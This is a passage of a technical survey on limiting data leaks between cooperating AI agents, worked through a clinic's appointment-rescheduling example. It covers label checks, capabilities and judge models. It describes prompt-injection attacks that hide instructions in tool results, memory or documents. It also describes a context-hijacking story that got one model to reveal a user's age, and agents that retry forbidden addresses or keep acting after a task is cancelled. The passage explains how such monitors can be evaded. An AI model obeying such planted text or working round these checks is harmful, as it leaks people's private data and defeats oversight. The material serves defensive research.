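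With four sensitive calls, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which an orchestrator at the hub passes on everything the workers exchange. It was about 4 points for a hierarchy with two managers under a supervisor, and 3 for a ring. A mesh, where every agent is linked to every other, did as well as the ideal.

The star does worst because everything passes through one context. After the hub forwards one sensitive result, it labels everything it forwards afterward as sensitive, including data for workers that had nothing to do with that result. The hub makes no tool calls, so this forwarding must account for the whole excess. In a hierarchy, two workers under the same manager can exchange data without involving the supervisor, which probably explains why it does slightly better. Across nine networks, those with a larger share of the possible direct links almost always lost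 less (a rank correlation of −0.96), although five of the nine were random networks of the same type.

This is a problem for orchestration, because the star is very common and is the arrangement the clinic uses. But a mesh is harder to monitor. Using 20 agents instead of five reduced the loss, because there were more separate contexts, but it also raises the number of links in a mesh from 10 to 190. A star with 20 workers has only 20 links. Gregory and colleagues found that random networks with about 30% of the possible links performed close to the mesh.

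Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. For example, the clinic could have one records agent do all the lookups. But if that agent sends its results through the orchestrator, the orchestrator still picks up the label. In the simulation, the star, the hierarchy and the ring fell further behind the ideal when fewer agents held the sensitive tools.

The simulation used no language models, so it can't show whether agents would have passed on secrets in their messages. It also counts every call made under a sensitive label as lost, whereas a real system might allow many of those calls. A calendar search under a "medical" label, for example, does no harm if the calendar may hold medical data. But the simulation also makes orchestrators look better than they should, because its hub only forwards data, while the clinic's orchestrator looks up the patient's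 whole record before it briefs other agents. Even the ideal network lost utility, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that rearranging agents can't replace a way of removing labels.

### Keeping the secret out of the planner's sight

The orchestrator can avoid taking on the data's label by not reading the data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this with variables. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the contents and checks their label against the recipient.

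At the clinic, the orchestrator would look up a record and receive placeholders instead of the field values. It would pass the placeholder for the available times to the scheduler and the one for the phone number to the notifier. Because the orchestrator hasn't read either value, it can still send messages to both agents.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable and take on the stricter label, or it can query a second model, which has no tools and reads the variable in isolation. FIDES can restrict this model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the clinic's policy could allow a yes-or-no answer to leave even when the source is medical. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 17 of them can identify one diagnosis among 131,072, so the clinic would also have to limit the number of questions.

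Hiding data works less well for what the patient types. Costa and colleagues label the user's messages public by default, so the remark about drowsiness could go to anyone. If the clinic labels the chat "medical" instead, the orchestrator takes on the strict label as soon as it reads the request. The clinic could have the isolated model read the message first and return only a time of day from a list, such as "afternoon", but then the clinic has to anticipate what patients will ask for.

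Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with attackers who hid instructions in the data. FIDES hid variables only because the data was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so the results are indirect evidence about privacy. They do show how label creep affects task completion with a real language model, GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The basic agent reads everything into its context.

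| Tasks | Basic agent, no label checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, no attack really succeeded against either agent, but the basic agent lost more than half of its banking tasks and over three quarters of its Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of them, but did worse on travel tasks, where the checks rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

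CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from data more strictly than FIDES does. FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents and change its plan, whereas CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the data contains. In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program without seeing retrieved data, and a quarantined model without tools reads the data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call. The record it keeps for each value is more like a permission than a simple label.

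*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. The claim about task performance looks generous, since Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such defences at up to 30% of tasks on the same benchmark. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and their own system completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL with the checks on.

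### Reading in a disposable branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read sensitive data in a temporary copy of itself. The copy, or child branch, starts with the parent's conversation and label. When the child reads the data, its label becomes stricter, while the parent's stays the same. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from closed lists, but no free text. The system checks the answer against this form and discards the child's transcript.

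The clinic's orchestrator could ask a child to read the record and return only the length of the visit in minutes and whether it needs a special chair, so the orchestrator never sees the word "infusion". However, a narrow format doesn't declassify the answer by itself, because a number can still carry information about the diagnosis. Someone at the clinic has to decide beforehand that the length of a visit may go to the scheduler. An attacker who controls the child can also make it return a false answer in the right format. Discarding the child doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a text message.

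APPA also checks labels before a tool runs. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A check on the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA works out the label the agent would have after reading and blocks the call if the recipient isn't cleared for it. It then lists ways to proceed, such as completing a missing step, using an approved redaction tool or asking for approval of that one call.

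Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 corporate workflows of their own design. With three recent models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the runs, and none of 600 attacks succeeded. With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. So most of APPA's usefulness came from helping the agent recover after a block. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the runs and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks, but their policies didn't encode several of the rules the workflows tested, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The corresponding author works at Archestra, a vendor, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

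Zhou and colleagues use a similar idea, in which a sub-agent reads data in isolation and returns a sealed, labeled value that the main agent can pass on without opening. The sub-agent keeps its tools, but its label limits how it can use them after it has read something. The models they tested resisted every AgentDojo attack unaided, so the researchers simulated the worst case by making sub-agents obey the hidden instructions. The label checks then stopped all the attacks. Even better models evidently still complete fewer tasks with the checks. Depending on the model, the agents completed 294 to 351 of 735 tasks with them and 494 to 558 without them.

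### Planning before reading

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, including calling a tool, choosing between two branches and showing something to the user. A checker works out the label each value would have and rejects the plan if any step would send data to a tool that isn't allowed to receive it. If the plan passes, an ordinary program carries it out exactly as written. The planner never sees the results, so they can't affect its label. It can reuse stored results in later requests, but it sees only a description of each one.

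Writing the plan first also helps protect privacy when an action reveals a secret that the message itself doesn't. Suppose the clinic sends a reminder only to patients who are starting chemotherapy. The text may say only "Please arrive ten minutes early", but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis. FIDES doesn't prevent this leak. In SPA, every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that leads to it, so the checker would reject the reminder.

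On AgentDojo, turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, and on a version in which tasks extend over several requests, from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data, so a system that checked only confidentiality would probably complete more tasks, but Girrens and Wang didn't test one. The checks also added little security in these tests, since only four of 949 attacks had succeeded without them.

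SPA does not let the planner try again within a request, because feedback from the checker could help an attacker find a plan that passes. If the insurer unexpectedly asks for the diagnosis, the request fails unless the clinic's plan already has a branch for that.

### Lowering a label

All these methods reduce label creep, but a clinic also has to release some information derived from secrets. The scheduler needs the length of the visit, which depends on the treatment. Declassification is a controlled decision to lower or remove a label. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify such decisions by what the system releases, who releases it, where in the system this happens and when. The clinic might let its records agent release the length of a visit, but not its type, in the hand-off to the scheduler, once the patient has asked for a new time. Sabelfeld and Sands say the main danger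 is that an attacker gets the release mechanism to give out more than its designers intended.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that protects a personal assistant from outsiders who try to extract someone's private data. Code outside the assistant's model intercepts every outgoing message and edit. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code calls a separate language model. That model sees only the protected records and the proposed output, not the conversation, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED.

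One of their attacks shows why the checker needs the records. An attacker gives the assistant a list of true and false statements about a patient and asks it to delete the errors. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but the statements it leaves are true. A filter looking for medical terms in the assistant's own words would find none, whereas the checker can compare the remaining statements with the patient's record.

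Across eight attacks, FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. With it, the assistant completed 72.4% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of five defences based on prompts or filtering models. Shim and colleagues also prove that protected information can't reach an unapproved recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is correct, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding what is safe, to a language model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

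FlowSeal's checker would also be too strict for the clinic, because it tests whether an output derives from a protected record, not whether the recipient should have it. "Two-hour visit" derives from the record, so the checker should block it unless the patient has approved the scheduler as a recipient. SafeFlow limits the model's role differently, by letting it identify the passages relevant to a release but allowing only fixed rules to authorise the release.

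Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting their agent ask a person to declassify data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. They prefer to have a person approve individual tool calls. Declassifying the diagnosis for the insurance checker would also have made it available to the notifier, whereas approving one message to the insurance checker permits only that message. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each such approval to one sender, one recipient and the exact content, and lets the sender use it once.

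Approvals take staff time, but labels can reduce the number needed, because an action needs approval only when the system can't show that it follows the rules. In tests on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues found that even basic label checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. However, an approval covers only the delivery. If the clinic's staff approve a reminder that names a treatment, the clinic's labels don't restrict what the messaging company does with it.

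## How do permissions that shrink at each delegation limit what an agent can release?

Suppose the patient decides to keep her Thursday appointment and cancels the request, but the notifier already has a text about Tuesday waiting to go out. The labels on her name and phone number haven't changed, so a label check lets the text through. Labels track data, but not who asked for an action or whether the request still stands, and both matter when agents act on one another's instructions. Security engineers handle this with capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions that specify who may do what with which data and where the data may go.

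### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy argues for capabilities with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated customers' code, had permission to write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one customer gave its name. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

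The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Tymshare instead let programs choose between their own authority and the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than those two sources of authority.

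With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. The token identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

The clinic's orchestrator is in the same position as the compiler because its account can open every patient's record. If a patient asks when her neighbour is coming in, a database that checks only the account will return the neighbour's record. Under a capability design, the patient's request would come with a permission for her own record, and the orchestrator would have to use that permission for the lookup.

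Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payment toolkit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values it supplies, so the developer has to add that check. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, a scripted model output contained a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code carried it out. A separate check against a list of verified accounts stopped the same request.

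### Permissions that only narrow

An orchestrator that creates workers has to give them some authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests using tokens that the sender can restrict before passing them on, for example to reading one folder. Passing on the orchestrator's own passwords and keys would give workers more authority than they need. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation".

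*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that a whole chain of agents stays within the original permission if permissions narrow at every step. If a worker's grant lies within the orchestrator's, and the grant of the worker's helper lies within the worker's, then the helper's grant also lies within the orchestrator's. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length. The proof assumes that something checks every action against the acting agent's grant.

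Popular coding agents often don't reduce permissions when they delegate. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that require authority, such as reading a credentials file, and identifies which agents could bring about each one. In OpenAI's Codex, subagents had the same authority as the main agent that spawned them. In OpenCode's Build mode, the main agent could bring about 537 of the outcomes on its own, and so could its subagents, including one meant only for exploring code. In Gemini CLI, the general subagent matched the main agent in most modes, but the investigator could only read files and the help agent could bring about none of the outcomes.

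*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a common format for tokens whose permissions can shrink at each delegation. It is an individual's draft for OAuth, the standard many websites use to grant limited access, and has no official standing yet. An agent can derive a token with no more authority than its own without contacting the issuer, and whoever receives a request can verify the whole delegation chain.

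Deriving a narrower token doesn't cancel the wider one. A reviewer on the OAuth mailing list asked what would stop a worker from reusing the orchestrator's token. Niyikiza (signing as Niki, 2026) replied that each token is tied to a private key, so a copy is useless without its holder's key. Someone who steals the key can still use that holder's authority until the token expires or is revoked. The design also assumes that agents don't share keys, so a developer running all the clinic's agents in one program would have to keep their keys separate.

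### What a DelegateGuard grant contains

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply narrowing permissions directly to the release of data. Their system is a reference monitor outside the language models. It checks tool calls, messages between agents, entries in shared memory and requests to create new workers. Each capability refers to a grant,

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds it, p is its purpose, L is the set of data labels it covers, O is the set of permitted operations and S is the set of permitted destinations. The number d limits how many further times agents can delegate the authority, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

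The clinic could write these grants for two of its workers, using a separate label for each kind of data:

| Part of the grant | Scheduler | Notifier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | move-appointment/book | move-appointment/confirm |
| Labels | Name, appointment type, available times, new time | Name, phone number, new time |
| Operations | Read, transmit | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | Calendar, orchestrator | Messaging company, orchestrator |
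| Further delegations | 0 | 0 |
| Revoked | No | No |

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor permits it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent holds the grant.
- The purpose of the action equals the grant's purpose or falls under it.
- The grant includes the operation.
- The grant includes every label on the data.
- The grant includes the destination.
- Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it.

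Suppose the notifier tries to send the messaging company a text with the patient's name and "Tuesday at three". The monitor permits the text because the notifier holds the grant, it is confirming an appointment, and the grant covers sending her name, phone number and new time to that company.

Suppose the scheduler tries to pass its notes, including the appointment type, directly to the notifier. The scheduler is allowed to handle the appointment type, but the notifier isn't among its permitted destinations, so the monitor blocks the transfer. Like a label check, the monitor stops this transitive disclosure without interpreting the notes.

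An agent can create a child grant only if its own grant is active and has at least one delegation left. The child's purpose must fall within the parent's, its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and it must have fewer delegations left. The scheduler has no delegations left, so it can't create a helper. If it had one delegation left, it could create a helper that only reads the calendar, but the monitor would refuse a helper that could write to the notifier.

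Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. When the patient cancels her request, the clinic revokes the orchestrator's grant. A text still waiting in the notifier's queue then fails the last condition, but revocation can't recall a text that has already been sent.

### One grant for the whole orchestrator is too broad

The orchestrator can pass on only what its own grant contains. If it has a single grant, that grant must cover every field that any worker needs, five of the eight in the patient's record, and list all three workers as destinations. The monitor checks labels and destinations separately, so it would let the orchestrator send any of the five fields to any of the three workers. Of these 15 possible releases, the task needs eight and the clinic's table forbids seven, such as giving the notifier the insurance number. The grant prevents the other nine forbidden releases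 by keeping the diagnosis, the medication and the unpaid balance from every worker.

Text from outsiders can exploit a grant that is broader than the task requires. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent sending a summary to Alice reads a document that contains the words "also copy finance-bob". If the grant names only Alice, the message to Bob fails. If it names both as possible recipients, the agent can follow the document's instruction and send Bob the summary without exceeding the grant.

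The clinic could match the table exactly by issuing the orchestrator three grants, one for each worker, with only that worker's fields in each. It could also use Wei and Xiong's own model, in which grants list effects, and each effect combines an action with specific data and a specific recipient. The clinic would then list the eight legitimate releases one by one. Wei and Xiong have specified this model but haven't measured it in use.

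Even a grant that matches the table doesn't prevent cumulative disclosure. DelegateGuard checks one action at a time and doesn't track what information the recipient already has, so a scheduler that has "every third Tuesday" in memory could still receive "two-hour infusion".

### How much the grants prevented

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, including summarising a confidential contract and reviewing code with an undisclosed security flaw. Each workflow had one legitimate destination for its private data. Attackers hid instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The attackers tried to make a worker send data to an outside address, create a helper with more authority than its own, or keep working after the user had cancelled the task.

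DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in the basic test and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. This confirms only that the program follows its specification, because every attack was designed to break one of its rules. DelegateGuard also gave the right answer for all 517,401 emails in a public archive from the company Enron, but this tested scale, since the monitor never reads an email's text.

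A more realistic test used 90 runs in which agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B exchanged several messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Half of the runs contained an attack. Without protection, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked. With DelegateGuard, nine leaked, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. In one attack on an email task, the model retried a forbidden address after a refusal, and DelegateGuard refused again.

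All nine leaks were in code review, where the legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read. Code review made up nine of the 45 attacked runs, so DelegateGuard stopped every leak in the other four workflows but none in code review. The 0.20 leak rate results from the researchers' choice to give one workflow in five a public destination, so it is a poor guide to the rate at a typical company.

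A later test used scripted agents instead of language models to compare DelegateGuard with simpler safeguards. These included an allowlist, which fixed the permitted destinations for each workflow, and an output monitor, which blocked any message that contained the secret.

| Safeguard | Attacked runs that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Static allowlist | 20% | 100% |
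| Label checks | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than an allowlist, which is far easier to build. But in ten further cases, DelegateGuard blocked every transmission and the allowlist let every one through. In five of these, a worker tried to finish a transmission after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker tried to send data its grant didn't cover to a destination on the allowlist.

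The researchers designed these ten cases to bring out the difference, so the cases don't show how often such errors arise. But over-sharing at the clinic also involves sending the wrong data to a permitted recipient, and it happens without any attacker. A label system that lists the permitted readers of each item could catch this error too. Capabilities mainly add a link to a particular agent and a live request, and a limit on what that agent can delegate.

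*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a related design on the larger AgentDojo benchmark. The system issues a signed token for a particular action on a particular resource. A token for a bank transfer, for example, can be used once, within 30 seconds. An agent can pass a token on within the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and with no more time or uses than the original had. The system also checks where sensitive values came from, so it rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text.

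With GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 33.2% to zero. Under attack, the agents completed 75.0% of their tasks with AGENTCAP and 75.7% without it. When there were no attacks, they completed 7.2 percentage points fewer with it. Suresh and Gao wrote the rules from the benchmark's task descriptions, so requests that nobody anticipated would probably cause more failures.

Like Faramesh, AGENTCAP restricts agents' actions but not what they tell one another. It could stop the clinic's notifier from opening a patient's record, but it couldn't stop the orchestrator from telling the notifier what the record contains.

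### A permitted destination that outsiders can read

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks follow from the design. Their Proposition 1 concerns any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and the chain of grants, and ignores what a message contains and how long it is. Such a monitor can't prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The proof goes as follows:

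1. Take a destination that an active grant permits and that an outsider can read. Some harmless message to it meets all the conditions, so the monitor permits that message.
2. Replace the text of the message with a secret, and keep the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination the same.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on the things that stayed the same, so it permits the new message too.
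4. The outsider reads the secret.

The proof depends on keeping the labels the same. If trustworthy software has labelled the secret and the grant doesn't include that label, the monitor receives a different request and refuses it. The proof therefore applies when the grant allows the secret's label, or when an agent can give data a false label.

In the code-review workflow, the worker has to discuss the security flaw in its comment, so its grant covers the flaw's label, and the monitor can't tell a discreet remark from a full description of how to exploit the flaw. The clinic would have the same problem if a patient asked for reminders that name her treatment. If the clinic used one "medical" label for everything in her file, permission to send the treatment's name would also cover her diagnosis. More specific labels would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to define and maintain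 them.

False labels are a problem only if agents can apply them. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches the data attaches the labels, and agents can't remove them. A separate test with 26 attacks was harsher because it let agents declare their own labels. Three attacks leaked data through DelegateGuard, all in code review, compared with 18 without protection. When the researchers added three more workflows with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data, but none did when every legitimate destination was treated as internal.

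The output monitor fails in the opposite way. It let no secrets out, but only 20% of the legitimate tasks succeeded, because it checked for secrets without checking who would receive them. In four of the five workflows, the task is to deliver private information to someone who should have it. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract needs to receive confidential information.

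Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using grants to decide whether an agent may send a kind of data to a destination, and adding a content check for destinations that outsiders can see. They haven't tested this combination. Agents should complete more tasks with it than with their output monitor, because most messages would never reach the content check. The check would still have to determine how much a public comment may reveal.

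### Who writes the first grant?

DelegateGuard prevents workers from exceeding the first grant, but it can't check whether that grant was sensible. A trusted component, the policy adapter, creates the grant from the user's request, and in the prototype it does so using templates. The researchers left the monitor unchanged and introduced mistakes into the adapter's output. With a minimal grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When the grant also included one outside address that the task didn't need, 30 succeeded. The other 15, which relied on cancelled tasks, still failed.

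Other mistakes were less dangerous in this test. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked every legitimate task but leaked no data. Adding unnecessary labels had no effect, because the attackers were trying to reach a forbidden address and extra labels don't help with that. At the clinic, though, adding "diagnosis" to the notifier's labels would let the notifier send a diagnosis to the messaging company, which is already a permitted destination.

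The clinic can write templates for common requests, such as moving an appointment. For unusual requests, a person or a model has to work out the permissions. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested two models on this job, using 100 descriptions of office tasks and a list of 15 possible permissions. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%.

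Even these imperfect grants were much tighter than the usual practice of giving an agent everything its department might need. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, limits by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure, and adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts permissions that the model wrongly withheld. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for enforcing the predictions. Permissions to read databases and send email outside the company accounted for 51% of the remaining unnecessary risk, and granting outside email when it isn't needed is the same sort of mistake that let 30 attacks through DelegateGuard.

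Tran-Truong and colleagues would therefore require the user's confirmation, or a rule set by the organisation, before any new outside destination is added to a grant. Confirmation may be a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action.

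The people who wrote rules stopped 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A clinic that asked only about new outside destinations would interrupt people less often than Yan's simulation did, so each question might get more attention, but Yan didn't test this.

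## How can a judge model weigh the task, the recipient and the onward route?

A judge model is a language model that reads a message and decides whether a release is appropriate, given the task and the recipient, unlike DelegateGuard's permission check, which never reads the text. It could recognise that a remark about drowsiness reveals a medication, or that an insurer's unexpected question makes it necessary to disclose a diagnosis. But the text can also mislead the model, so designers have to choose carefully what to include in its input.

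### Choosing the data in advance

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) built an early example in *AirGapAgent*, for a personal assistant that deals with outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. They were worried about "context hijacking", in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify sharing more. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn the user's age. One model agreed that revealing the user's age was worth it to prevent the attack.

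AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and data before any contact with the outsider and picks out the fields the task requires. The second talks to the outsider and has access to only those fields. Nothing the outsider writes reaches the minimiser, so even an outsider with a convincing story can get only the fields already chosen. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, as a doctor might, the system can ask the user.

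The researchers invented 20 people and had the agents answer questions about them during tasks such as arranging a job interview. In the table, utility is the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which it protected the data.

| Model and design | Utility, ordinary questions | Privacy, ordinary questions | Utility, hijacking | Privacy, hijacking |
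|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, one model | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, one model | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

Separating the models stopped most of the hijacking, but with Gemini Ultra it also lowered utility by ten points, because the minimiser held back fields that the task needed. These figures probably overstate Gemini Ultra's performance, because it also wrote the answer key. The researchers checked the key by hand, but some odd judgements remain. For example, the key allows an assistant arranging a job interview to share the user's holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer has to plan shifts.

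The minimiser also depends on a clear description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as health care, privacy on ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The clinic's minimiser would need to know that the patient wants to move Thursday's appointment. If the orchestrator summarised this as "help the patient", the check would be weaker.

The design also assumes that the user is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a patient using a clinic's agent might ask about her neighbour. The minimiser would then pick fields for a task it should have refused.

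### Dividing up the judgement

In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated whether several models can judge better than one. In their main test, three people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague and other matters that everyone may know, and then the colleague joins them. The system must write a summary that includes the public information and leaves out the secret. An Extractor lists what happened, a Checker sorts the events into public and private, and an Executor writes the summary.

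The table gives results for GPT-4o. In some arrangements the Executor could also read the meeting's transcript.

| Arrangement | Leaked the secret | Omitted public information | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One model, told to work in steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three models, private events marked, transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Three models, private events marked, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
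| Three models, public events only, no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

Li and colleagues highlight the fall in leaks from 23.0% to 5.0%, but omissions rose from 12.0% to 20.0% in that arrangement, so the share of summaries with a fault barely changed. The best arrangement reduced faults to 17.5%, although the margins of error are about five or six points either way. With Llama 3.1 70B, a different arrangement worked best, cutting faults from 48.5% to 20.5%. It passed on only public events but let the Executor read the transcript. A clinic that changed models would therefore have to test its arrangement again.

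Most of these arrangements would be unsuitable for hand-offs between agents with different rights, because the Executor receives the secret, either with a warning attached or in the transcript. The score counts only what appears in the summary, but if the Executor were the clinic's notifier, giving it the secret would already be over-sharing. The arrangement in the last row of the table comes closest to what the clinic needs, because its Executor sees only what the Checker has passed as public. GPT-4o still leaked the secret in 15.0% of those summaries, presumably because the Checker had let it through.

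A second benchmark, PrivacyLens, covers agents that send messages and use tools. On this benchmark, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o protected private information 15 to 19 percentage points more often with the three-model design, with almost no loss of helpfulness. However, somebody has to write the Checker's rules for each field of work, and the extra calls take time and computing power.

### Harmless answers that add up

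A judge that considers one release at a time would let the scheduler learn that a patient comes every third Tuesday and, later, that her visits are two-hour infusions. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether agents can prevent this kind of cumulative disclosure. In one example, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. By questioning each agent in turn, an attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. Together, these facts suggest that John is worried about his heart, which no agent's data records.

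The researchers tested harmful and harmless lines of questioning across 119 scenarios. Both kinds combined several answers. They gave the attacker a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. Each table cell gives the share of harmful attempts that failed, then the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
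| Reasoning, with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The list and a history of past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Votes by all agents, with shared histories | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

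With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than chance at telling harmful attempts from harmless ones. For each model, the two kinds failed at exactly the same rate.

How much a history helped depended on the model's ability to use it. With a history, GPT-5 stopped 92.1% of harmful attempts, up from 75.9%, while letting through almost as many harmless ones. The history made little difference to Gemini's results and did not improve Qwen's. Even if the clinic gives its judge a full record of what the scheduler knows, the judge may still overlook the connection between the infusion and the Tuesdays.

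Patil and colleagues recommend having all agents vote. If we average the two figures in each cell, this method ranks first for Gemini, but single-agent voting is slightly ahead for Qwen and the simple history is slightly ahead for GPT-5. Voting by all agents also requires each agent to see what the others were asked and how they answered, which can itself spread private data. A control layer that keeps its own record of releases avoids this problem.

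*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) gives some reason to think that long histories matter less than the first few messages. In 970 runs, the agents' communications disclosed a new protected value 311 times. Of these disclosures, 188 came between the first and third turns, and only 69 between the tenth and the twentieth. But these figures count only disclosed values and leave out conclusions that a recipient could draw from permitted facts. *InferPriv* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, found that recipients could infer considerably more than the assistants disclosed directly. Telling the assistants to protect privacy reduced these inferences but did not eliminate them.

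Timetables are particularly hard to strip of private information. *MNC* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which deleting words such as "medical" isn't enough, because the pattern of someone's free time can reveal why they are busy. At the clinic, the cycle of every third Tuesday shows only when several bookings are read together.

### A budget for what recipients can infer
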